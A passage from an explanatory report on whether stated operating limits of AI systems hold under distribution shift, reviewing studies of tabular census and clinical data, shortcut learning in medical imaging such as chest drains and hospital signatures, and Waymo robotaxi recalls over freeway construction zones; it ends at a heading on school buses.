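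Making two sets of inputs look alike can put their correct answers in conflict, as Zhao and colleagues described, and the satellite examples show this in practice. The training method in the last row made the older and newer images hard to distinguish by their internal features. This reduced the loss from changed inputs from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the model then lost 5.3 points because the relation between those features and the correct answers had changed, so it did hardly any better on the newer images overall. A developer who checked only whether the features matched would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

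The method has limits that matter for an operating envelope. It needs outcomes from the new setting, so it can explain a failure only after the failure has begun. It also compares only situations that occur in both settings, so no valid split exists if the settings have no situations in common.

### Hidden factors in ordinary tables

Education was left out artificially, but Reddy and colleagues looked for hidden factors in eight standard tables, including data on hospital readmission, income and food stamps. They argue that a shift in such a factor should change the inputs, the outcomes and the relations between them, and they report all of these changes in every table. However, seven of their eight estimates of conditional shift exceed one bit of information, the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome, so the sizes of these estimates can't be right. Other causes, such as a change in the law, could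 also produce several shifts at once.

Their comparison of different sets of variables is more useful. In new settings, a model that used only likely causes of the outcome was right 69.9% of the time, while the same kind of model given every available variable was right 77.0% of the time. This supports the intermediate view, because a variable that doesn't cause the outcome can still help as a sign of something that does. Models trained to rely on relations that stay constant across settings did worse than ordinary ones.

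Reddy and colleagues simulated a relation that looks reversed when data from different settings are pooled. Summary figures for each setting, such as the average and spread of the input, were enough for a model to recover the true direction. Adding a variable influenced by the hidden factor improved the model's predictions further. But the researchers conclude that no finite set of recorded variables or proxies can fully remove the ambiguity that hidden factors cause.

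Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, examined moves between American states on a much larger scale. For three prediction tasks, they trained models on one state's census data and used them in another, giving 7,650 pairs. They used Cai and colleagues' method to rank the pairs by how much the conditional shift had reduced performance.

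Zeng and colleagues also tried to supply some of the missing context by giving their models Wikipedia text about each state's economy. This raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, for predicting who had public health insurance by an average of 1.4 points, and by 1.7 points in the 500 pairs with the worst conditional shifts. They note that finding the best background information takes considerable work.

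Retraining part of the model on just 32 labelled people from the new state improved performance on the insurance task by 1.2 points on average, and by 5.4 points in the worst 500 pairs. A few direct observations from the target can therefore improve performance more than a general description of the setting, at least where the relation has changed most.

### How much the recorded variables explain

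Social scientists face a similar question when a programme works better in one place than another. In *Is it who you are or where you are?*, Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2021) reanalysed experiments on welfare-to-work programmes at 59 sites in seven American states. Each site had randomly assigned its participants, 69,399 in all, to attend job training or be barred from it. The researchers measured the effect of training on the chance of having a job two years later.

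The effect varied between sites, with a standard deviation of 6.0 percentage points. The participants also differed, and the experiments had recorded 23 of their characteristics, including past earnings, education and number of children. Lu and colleagues reweighted the participants so that every site had nearly the same mix of these characteristics as the whole population. This lowered the standard deviation only to 5.7 points. Since 1 − (5.7 / 6.0)² is just under 0.10, the recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the variance.

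This figure is uncertain because reweighting made a few people count heavily, which reduced the effective number of participants at the median site from 729 to 181. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted standard deviation runs from 3.6 to 8.3 points. At the lower end, the recorded characteristics would explain about 64% of the variation, and at the upper end, adjusting for them would increase the variation.

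Before the adjustment, a group of sites called Project Independence appeared to have the least effective programmes. After reweighting, the programmes in another group of experiments appeared less effective, and Project Independence's poor result may have been partly due to participants who were harder to help. Recorded variables can thus explain a particular difference while leaving most of the general variation unexplained. The rest may reflect the sites, such as how they ran the training, or participant characteristics that nobody recorded.

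An average over all users can also hide differences between groups. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, developed a test for groups that suffer an unusually large loss in performance. It searches one part of the data for a badly affected group and uses another part to check that the loss is real. If the loss is larger than an agreed tolerance, a second stage tests which recorded variables could account for it.

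Singh and colleagues tried the test on a model that predicted public health insurance from census data in Nebraska. When they moved the model to Louisiana, its accuracy fell by 13.7 percentage points overall, but by 19.4 points in a group containing about half of Louisiana's people. The test identified demographic variables as a possible explanation. They then updated the model only for that group, using only those variables. This raised the area under the curve, a standard measure of how well the model ranks people, from 69.2 to 74.8. Retraining the model for everyone raised it to 73.0 and made predictions worse for some other people.

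In their other case, a model predicted which patients would be readmitted to hospital. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 points between two hospitals, and by 15.4 points in a group of about 42% of patients. The test pointed to the number of emergency visits, which the researchers found the two hospitals had extracted differently from their records. After they corrected this variable, the test no longer found a significant loss from changed inputs. This is an example of the lenient inspector's problem in real data. A variable can be included in the envelope and have every value within its range, yet mean something different in the new setting.

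The second stage of the test marks a variable as a possible explanation when the data fail to rule it out, so a small dataset may leave many possible explanations. Singh and colleagues expect a human expert to decide which one is correct.

### Predicting the size of what is missing

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) asked whether recorded variables might be useful even when they don't explain a difference. Two places that differ a lot in their recorded variables might also differ a lot in their unrecorded ones. If so, the recorded differences could at least show how wrong a prediction might be.

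The data came from two large projects in which different laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. Many Labs 1 included 36 sites and tested, among other things, whether people choose differently when a question mentions gains instead of losses. The Pipeline project tested ten hypotheses about moral judgement on 29 groups of participants. Together, the projects provided 680 studies of 25 hypotheses across 65 sites. The laboratories recorded participant characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political views.

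The organisers of the Pipeline project invited laboratories with access to people in whom they expected the original result to recur, while Many Labs 1 accepted volunteer laboratories without this requirement. Differences between sites might therefore have been smaller in the Pipeline project.

For each pair of sites that had tested the same hypothesis, Jin and colleagues treated one as the source and the other as the target. They used all the source data, but only the recorded characteristics of the people at the target, to calculate a range that was supposed to contain the target's result 95% of the time. They then checked whether the actual result fell within that range.

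Ranges that assumed no difference between the sites contained the result too rarely. Two standard ways of adjusting for the recorded characteristics also failed, and sometimes did worse than no adjustment. The adjusted estimates weren't necessarily closer to the true results, and their ranges were too narrow to cover the remaining differences. Covariate shift therefore didn't explain why results differed between laboratories that had tried to run identical experiments.

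To compare the recorded and unrecorded differences, Jin and colleagues put both on a common scale. For each recorded characteristic, they divided the difference between the two sites' averages by the standard deviation at the source, and then combined the results:

recorded shift = √(average of (difference in means)² / variance).

If two sites differ by 0.3 standard deviations in age, 0.1 in education and 0.2 in income, the recorded shift is √((0.09 + 0.01 + 0.04) / 3), or about 0.22.

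To measure the unrecorded part, they took the difference in results that remained after adjusting for the recorded characteristics. They then divided it by the standard deviation of the part of the individual data that those characteristics couldn't predict. This standardisation was essential, as the other measures they tried either showed no useful relation or gave much wider ranges.

On this scale, the unrecorded shift was usually smaller than the recorded one. Both tended to be larger between an American and a foreign site than between two American sites, and both varied across hypotheses. When the unrecorded shift was large, the recorded one tended to be large too.

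This relation gives a simple way to predict a range for an average. Suppose a study measures people's average score on a questionnaire, and individual scores still vary with a standard deviation of 10 points after accounting for the recorded characteristics. If the recorded shift is 0.22, the predicted range is the adjusted average plus or minus 2.2 points (0.22 × 10). The recorded variables limit the size of the error but don't show its direction.

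Ranges of this kind contained the target's result about 95% of the time for most hypotheses. Ranges that allowed for the worst possible unrecorded shift were also reliable, but much wider. In another test, Jin and colleagues used results for other hypotheses at the same sites to learn how large the unrecorded shift usually was compared with the recorded one. These ranges also contained the target's result close to 95% of the time, and were almost as narrow as ranges calculated from the true relation between the two shifts.

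### Why the pattern might appear

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of random shifts. They divide all combinations of recorded and unrecorded characteristics into many small groups that are equally common at the source. Many chance events, such as who happens to see an advertisement for the study, make each group a little more or less common at the target. These changes are independent of one another and don't favour any kind of person.

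Such accidents disturb recorded and unrecorded characteristics alike. The recorded ones therefore act as a sample from which a researcher can estimate the strength of the whole disturbance. Under the model, the typical squared change in one recorded characteristic, in standard deviations, is

1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + δ²,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of participants at the two sites and δ is the strength of the random shift. The corresponding figure for the unrecorded part is

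1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + κδ²,

where κ lies between 0 and 1. It is the share of the unexplained variation that comes from participants' characteristics. The rest comes from the random assignment of people to treatments, which the experimenters control and which doesn't shift. The unrecorded part therefore tends to be no larger than the recorded part.

A single characteristic is a poor guide because it may happen to stay the same while much else changes. Averaging over several steadies the estimate. The squared measure typically varies by about 63% of its average value with five uncorrelated characteristics, and by about 20% with 50.

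The model doesn't fully explain the good results. If κ were 1 and there were many recorded characteristics, the unrecorded shift would be smaller than the recorded one only about 68% of the time. The experiments had a much higher success rate, which might not hold in a different field.

Small studies can also produce part of the pattern by themselves, as the formulas show. With 100 participants at each site, sampling error alone contributes 0.02 to both expressions, whereas a random shift of 0.1 standard deviations contributes at most 0.01. The two measures would then look similar even if the unrecorded shift had little to do with the recorded one. Sampling error did not explain the whole pattern, because ranges that allowed only for sampling error were too narrow. But a system with millions of users would have almost no sampling error, so it would test the relation more strictly.

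Jin and colleagues warn that the model may fail when someone deliberately changes who is recruited. In their example, one team studies university students and another repeats the study with only middle-aged people. This makes one large change in age, rather than a collection of small accidental changes, and may bring particular unrecorded differences with it, such as work experience.

Operating envelopes make this problem more dangerous. A company that expands to a new city will often stay within its envelope by choosing streets, speeds and weather that match those in its tests. This selection keeps the recorded shift small, but local driving habits or the layout of roadworks may differ as much as ever. Anyone who uses the recorded shift to bound the possible error will therefore become more confident as the company matches the listed variables more closely, even if the unrecorded differences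 remain large.

### What would settle the question for deployed systems

Jin and colleagues analysed psychology experiments, but their calculation can apply to any average, including a failure rate. A direct test would run one unchanged version of an AI system in many settings. In each setting, researchers would record the envelope variables and label a random sample of cases as successes or failures. They would then calculate the recorded and unrecorded shifts for every pair of settings, using a list of variables fixed before they saw any failures.

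With 1,000 labelled cases in each setting, the standard error of the difference between two settings would be about 0.045 standard deviations, small enough to detect an unrecorded shift of 0.1 or more fairly reliably. Zeng and colleagues' census pairs could serve as a first trial, since they already include outcomes. However, laws and benefits differ between states, so if the pattern failed there, it could still hold under small, accidental changes.

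The test should separate gradual changes, such as a slowly changing mix of users, from deliberate ones, such as opening in a new city under the same envelope. If the unrecorded shift were usually smaller than the recorded one in both cases, regulators would have good reason to use recorded changes as a warning of hidden ones. If this held only for gradual changes, each deliberate expansion would need its own labelled sample. Researchers should also calculate the limits from earlier deployments and check them on later ones, because a relation fitted after the fact can look more reliable than it is. Variables that were not used to choose the sites would be especially valuable, since the operator wouldn't have made them match.

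Even a stable relation might be too loose for rare failures. If a system fails in 0.1% of cases, the standard deviation of its failure indicator (1 for a failure, 0 for a success) is about 3.2 percentage points, so an unrecorded shift of only 0.1 standard deviations could raise the failure rate to about 0.42%. If a system fails once in a million cases, the same shift could raise the rate about a hundredfold. For safety-critical systems, the test would therefore have to show that the unrecorded shift is far smaller than 0.1 standard deviations, which would require many more labelled cases.

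## Can the features that matter be named before a failure? Evidence from medical imaging

Defenders of explicit limits expect experts to name the variables that decide whether a system works, while critics expect neural networks to use features that no expert would think to list. Medical imaging allows a fair test of the two views because radiologists know their images well, hospitals record many details about each scan, and researchers can re-examine the same images to look for the cause of a failure.

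Most of the evidence concerns shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a spurious feature instead of signs of the disease. According to the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), such a model fails when the feature disappears, reverses or moves to a new setting.

For an operating envelope, it matters when someone could have written the clue down. The hospital may already have recorded it, so testers only had to use the record. An expert may have been able to name it even though nobody had recorded it. Or nobody may have been able to describe it until they had studied the failure.

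### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays. They had 112,120 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. Radiologists' reports mentioned pneumonia for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but for only about 1% of the others.

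The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

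The higher figure was misleading even for the hospitals it came from. On Mount Sinai images alone the AUC was 0.805, and on NIH images alone it was 0.733. When a test mixes the two, a program can do well just by ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. Ranking patients this way without using the X-rays gave an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It partly used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. But covering the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

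*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* points out that the ability to detect the hospital from an image doesn't prove that a diagnostic network relies on it. Another experiment by Zech and colleagues provides evidence of such reliance. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the trained network had an AUC of 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana. The researchers had changed only how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, so the network had evidently used that link.

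The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. Networks trained on images from a single hospital also did about as well on the Indiana images as on images from that hospital. Still, every image came with the name of its hospital, so testers could have exposed the problem by reporting results for each hospital separately.

Experts would have found the scanner harder to anticipate. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. Zech and colleagues learned afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different makers, and that the archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours, so that air appeared white. They noticed this only by looking through the images by hand. An expert might well have listed the scanner's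 maker, but would have needed to know this archive to list the inverted colours.

Experts' knowledge has also directly improved models. X-rays can pass through a patient from front to back or from back to front, and radiologists routinely note which. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a network trained so that its predictions did not depend on this direction. The network did better at outside hospitals than an ordinary one.

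### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

A single diagnosis can cover groups of patients who look quite different to a network. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, tried several ways to find such groups. In one, an expert lists more detailed categories and labels the test images with them.

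A hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994 found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but about seven of the twelve misses. Doctors ordinarily describe fractures by their location and appearance, so a list of features written before the failures could have included both cervical location and subtlety.

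The team found its best-known example by looking through the mistakes of a network that detected collapsed lungs in the NIH X-rays. A radiologist noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, a tube that lets out trapped air. A drain means that doctors have already found and treated the collapse. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains. The network's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Its positive predictions were correct 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% in the group without.

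About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain, which kept the overall AUC at 0.87. Few patients arriving at an emergency department would have a drain yet, and untreated patients are the ones in danger. The network could therefore do much worse there, even if the patients' ages and the scanner matched those in the test.

Someone could have named chest drains as a relevant feature before the failure. Zech and colleagues had already warned that a network might learn to detect drains instead of collapsed lungs, and radiologists know that doctors often treat collapsed lungs with drains. But the dataset did not record which images showed drains, so checking required labelling images by hand.

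Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that an expert's list does not protect against groups the expert left out, and that new treatments can make the list obsolete. A reviewer who studies the network's mistakes may also overlook rare groups. The researchers therefore also tried a clustering algorithm, which sorts images by the network's internal features. Among images of collapsed lungs, chest drains appeared in 17% of a cluster with many errors and 84% of a cluster with few. On a set of bone X-rays, however, the algorithm failed to separate the groups the radiologist had identified.

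### The same shortcut in foundation models

The shortcut persisted after researchers had named the chest drain. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then used for many tasks) that had learned from medical images and text. Five were better at detecting collapsed lungs when a drain was present, scoring 0.09 to 0.30 higher on a measure that combines precision with the share of cases found and adjusts for how rare the condition is. The sixth did little better than guessing on most conditions.

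In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal features of one of these models. The final classifier had an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without, but this small gap is weak evidence that the model ignores drains. The researchers split the images by drain both for patients with a collapsed lung and for those without, so the drain could not help the classifier within either group. A program that detected only drains would also have shown no gap, because its AUC would have been 0.5 in both groups.

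Pedersen and colleagues also used a Spanish collection whose records included the scanner's maker. Collapsed lungs were more than seven times as common in training images from one maker as in those from the other. The classifiers' confidence rose at an early stage of the network, as it does when a model relies on noise spread across the image. But one maker's images also had a letter R in the corner, and the researchers could not tell whether the classifiers were relying on the noise or the letter. A recorded variable can therefore reveal a risk without identifying the feature behind it.

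### Equal on the test, different in use

When a clue such as a drain predicts the answer throughout the training data, most training runs are likely to produce a model that uses it, just as all the CoinRun agents learned to run right. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) instead studies failures that differ from one run to the next. It calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The standard test can't distinguish these models, so which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary details, such as the random starting values.

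The researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their AUCs were close together on the standard test of 3,712 images, but varied more on 287 images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. Sampling error alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. Two of the networks gave about equally reliable probabilities as each other on each of the four camera types in the training data, but their reliability differed markedly on the fifth.

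Ten networks for identifying skin conditions also differed noticeably in accuracy on part of the ordinary test set, the images of skin type IV on a standard six-point scale from pale to dark. These made up about a fifth of the images. D'Amour and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, and sampling error could explain the differences for other skin types.

The researchers could train more networks on everyday photographs, and the pattern was much clearer there. Fifty networks identified an average of 75.9% of the objects correctly, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. When the photographs were heavily pixelated, the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, and a network's ordinary score was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated images.

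An envelope tested with one network may not suit the next, as with the maze agents that differed only in their random seed. Suppose a developer adds the fifth camera to the envelope because one retina network does well on it. A retrained network could pass the same standard test and still fail on that camera, so the developer has to test every permitted camera again after each retraining.

The retina experiment also supports the engineers. Camera type is easy to record, and the networks behaved more alike on most of the cameras in their training data. An envelope limited to those cameras would have excluded the camera on which the networks disagreed most.

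### Recorded groups against discovered groups

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, compared recorded variables with groups that an algorithm finds without using those variables. They trained one network to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and another to detect malignant skin lesions. The X-rays came with 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex, other illnesses and visible artefacts. The skin records included the size and colour of each lesion.

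The algorithm uses a general-purpose image model to turn each image into a list of numbers. It then sorts the images into 15 groups with similar numbers and similar predictions from the diagnostic network, without using the recorded attributes or the correct diagnoses. The researchers fitted the groups on one set of images and measured accuracy on another. They defined the performance gap as the best group's accuracy minus the worst group's.

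The researchers first checked the method on X-rays to which they had added two marks, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. Both marks were more common on images that showed the disease. The researchers treated the lines as a recorded attribute and the tag as a hidden one. Grouping the images by whether they had the lines missed the much larger gap that the tag caused, but the algorithm found it without information about either mark.

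In both sets of real images, the discovered groups revealed larger gaps in accuracy than the recorded attributes did. Most of the X-ray groups had an accuracy of about 90%, but the algorithm consistently found some below 60% that the recorded attributes had not exposed. In the skin data, it found a group of 738 lesions that the network classified correctly only 5% of the time. Only 17 of these were malignant, so the network must have labelled at least 680 benign lesions as malignant.

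Part of this difference probably comes from the method. The algorithm groups images partly by the network's prediction. Because malignant lesions are rare, most of the lesions that the network calls malignant will be benign, so a group made up mostly of such lesions will almost automatically have low accuracy. Splitting by age or sex mixes the same lesions with many that the network correctly calls benign. The researchers also split by only one recorded attribute at a time, whereas an expert might have listed a combination, such as small, pale lesions in older patients. The tests with artificial marks partly address this objection, because the hidden groups in those tests were known to be real.

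The discovered X-ray groups did not match the patients' age, sex or ethnicity. The skin groups did match visual features such as colour and area, but splitting the lesions by those features alone did not expose the same gap. Nobody asked radiologists or dermatologists to describe the groups. The results are therefore evidence that the variables hospitals record do not capture these groups, but much weaker evidence that experts could not have named them.

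Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, tried to connect hidden groups with familiar names. When records are missing, their system estimates attributes such as age group or image quality from the image itself, after calibrating these estimates on a small set of images with complete records. The attribute with the largest gap in accuracy was the patient's age for retina photographs (18.2 percentage points) and location on the body for skin lesions (50.3 points).

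Li and colleagues conclude that no single list of subgroups works for every kind of medical image. Experts in each field would need to write their own. The skin result is encouraging for those experts, though, because a lesion's location is normally recorded in a patient's notes. The system can't discover a new kind of attribute, because it chooses only among those its designers supplied.

The best candidate for a feature that nobody could have listed comes from *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, by Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) of the medical-imaging company AZmed. Any chest X-ray is a sum of coarse patterns, such as the broad shape of the chest, and fine ones, such as sharp edges and grain. Halimi and colleagues calculated how much of each X-ray consisted of patterns at each scale, then grouped the X-rays whose profiles across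 these scales had a similar shape.

Networks trained on X-rays from one hospital were tested on three other collections. For fluid around the lungs in the NIH images, groups of patients split by age, sex or the direction of the X-rays had AUCs between 0.824 and 0.863. A group with unusual profiles had an AUC of only 0.645.

That group combined all the clusters with fewer than ten images, so its images had little in common except their rare profiles. The networks did worse than average on these images in seven of nine combinations of disease and collection, and better in the other two. Visible and demographic differences did not readily explain the results. Few radiologists would have thought to use the shape of a frequency profile as an envelope variable. But now that researchers have found it, it could serve as one, because a computer can calculate it for any new image.

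### Which features someone could have listed

The following table sorts the main cases by when a developer could have put the feature in an envelope.

| Feature | Source | When someone could have listed it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital and department | Zech and colleagues | Already recorded, but pooled tests ignored it |
| Type of retina camera | D'Amour and colleagues | Already recorded, but the standard test did not cover new cameras |
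| Location of a skin lesion | Li and colleagues | Already recorded, but overall accuracy hides it |
| Chest drain | Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | Experts could name it, but the dataset did not record it |
| Type and visibility of a hip fracture | Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | Experts could name it, but the original labels did not include it |
| Inverted colours | Zech and colleagues | Only after someone inspected the images |
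| Rare frequency profile | Halimi and colleagues | Only after researchers studied the failures |
| X-ray groups with accuracy below 60% | Bissoto and colleagues | Nobody has named the cause |

Experts could have named most of these features in advance, and they now have a longer list of known shortcuts to start from. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) traces shortcuts to imaging protocols, scanners, hospital workflows and imbalances between groups of patients. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) adds the marks that surgeons draw on skin, but reports that networks can also exploit subtle cues that people do not readily see.

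The table probably overstates how well experts can name these features before a failure. Researchers can more easily publish a shortcut if they can describe it, so shortcuts that nobody has named are less likely to appear in the literature. A shortcut such as a chest drain also seems obvious once somebody has pointed it out.

### Adding discovered features to the envelope

Engineers who keep revising the envelope can add a feature as soon as someone discovers it. A developer who knows about chest drains can test the model separately on patients with and without them, and require good results for both groups. For tables of hospital data, *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to attribute a loss of performance to individual recorded variables.

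Developers can also try to remove a known shortcut from the model. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes an experiment on a foundation model for microscope images of tissue. A correction to the model's features reduced the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The review warns that such a correction can remove useful information, because the hospital or scanner may be related to how severe or common a disease is.

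A new envelope variable needs reliable labels too. A neural network produced the NIH drain labels for images without a collapsed lung. When Pedersen and colleagues inspected five of these images, they found visible drains in three that the network had labelled as having none. A tester relying on such labels would put patients in the wrong groups and could underestimate the gap between the groups.

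### A prospective test of experts' lists

Most of these cases show only what experts can recognise in hindsight. In a fairer test, experts would name the features in advance. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that professional bodies could agree on which groups a developer must report. Several independent panels of radiologists, technicians and engineers could each write such a list for a new system before anyone had seen its errors. They would also state which values or combinations they expected to cause trouble, because a list of every variable could never be wrong. The organisers would then allow no changes to the lists and record every listed variable at a set of hospitals that had supplied no training data.

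Next, the organisers would train perhaps ten versions of the system with different random seeds and run them on labelled images from those hospitals. They would use an algorithm to search half of the images for groups with poor results, then check whether those groups also did badly in the other half. They should compare groups of similar size, since very small groups can have extreme results by chance, and include random groups matched for size and share of sick patients, a control that Halimi and colleagues used in part of their study. To avoid the problem in the skin data, the organisers should report missed cases and false alarms separately. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% with 80% probability would take about 680 images in each group.

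Finally, a new panel that had not seen the lists would describe what the images in each discovered group had in common. If the groups mostly disappeared once the organisers accounted for the listed variables, and this held for all ten versions, the experts would have identified the features that mattered in advance. If large gaps remained and the new panel could easily describe the groups, the lists would have been too short, and better procedures for writing them might help. If the gaps remained and the new panel could not say what the images shared, the critics would be right about that system.

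## Do stated limits hold on the road? Robotaxi failures under permitted conditions

Researchers can't recreate the exact road conditions of a robotaxi failure the way they can re-examine an old X-ray, so most evidence about these failures comes from what companies report to regulators. Waymo has the most useful record because California publishes the conditions under which Waymo's cars may drive, and the company must explain each recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

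A road failure can relate to the operating envelope in three ways. In an undetected exit, the car leaves its permitted conditions and neither the car nor its operator detects this. An unlisted condition is one that the envelope doesn't mention but that determines the outcome. A mishandled condition is one that the envelope permits but the car handles badly. Unlisted and mishandled conditions both produce in-envelope failures.

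### What the permits cover

In August 2026 Waymo restated its broad California terms, which include freeways and all other roads "accessible for ride-hailing and goods delivery services". The terms had not changed since the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved them in March 2025, but the permitted area had grown. In November 2025 the DMV approved an expansion that included San Diego and Sacramento, according to Waymo's request to the Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026). The commission gave its own approval in August 2026 (CPUC, 2026).

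Other companies have accepted much tighter limits. One version of the California DMV's *autonomous vehicle testing permit holders* restricts WeRide to daytime driving at up to 50 miles per hour, in no more than light rain. Zoox may drive at up to 40 miles per hour in Foster City and 45 in San Francisco.

The California DMV requires applicants for a deployment permit to identify the operational design domain and describe any "commonly occurring" restricted conditions, but not rare ones. Testing would not reliably reveal the rare ones either. Draft rules from the California DMV (2025) would require most manufacturers to drive at least 50,000 test miles throughout the intended domain before applying for a first deployment permit. A test of that length would usually miss a condition that occurs once in a million miles.

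### Thirteen entries into freeway construction zones

A recall of driving software is a formal notice of a safety defect, which the company can usually fix by updating the cars remotely. In June 2026 Waymo recalled the software in all 3,871 of its cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed.

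Waymo described 13 such entries. In the first six, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

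Waymo attributed the May entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Better perception would address the second cause, but it wouldn't help a car that recognises a row of cones and drives between them anyway. Waymo did not report how many of the seven cars made each mistake.

The update addressed both. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures, in effect adding a recorded variable. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

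Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. Waymo's cars share their software, so a layout of cones that misleads one car will probably mislead the next. Seven entries on one day may therefore be closer to one failure observed seven times than to seven independent failures. The usual formulas for failure rates, including Wiesbrock's formula for the number of test cases, are risky to apply here because they assume that cases are drawn independently.

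### The November ban and two more recalls

Waymo's cars began entering closed freeway lanes again in the autumn. The company reported eight entries between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The last three cars drove into lanes that crews had closed off with cones, three days after a software update on 6 November. The update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall report quoted by Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

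California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. According to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, it cited two incidents. In one, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break on Highway 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across every lane with their lights on to hold back the vehicles behind them. Rivers reports that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

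The date of the Highway 101 entry is uncertain. A DMV spokesperson said it happened on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). If so, the cars involved were not the three that Waymo reported for 9 November, and they entered the closure before the update.

Waymo then stopped freeway driving in every market. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering what appears to be its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. The first concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from those events and was still working on a remedy (Shepardson, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

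The other recall concerned intersections where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the cars for this problem on 6 November.

A Waymo spokesperson described the two recalls as "standard steps" in refining the technology as it takes on more complex driving. But after the June recall, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman counted three problems (construction zones, flooded roads and school buses) for which Waymo had tried a quick fix and then had further incidents and a recall. The entries of 9 November, three days after an update, fit the same pattern.

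### School buses and a change of software

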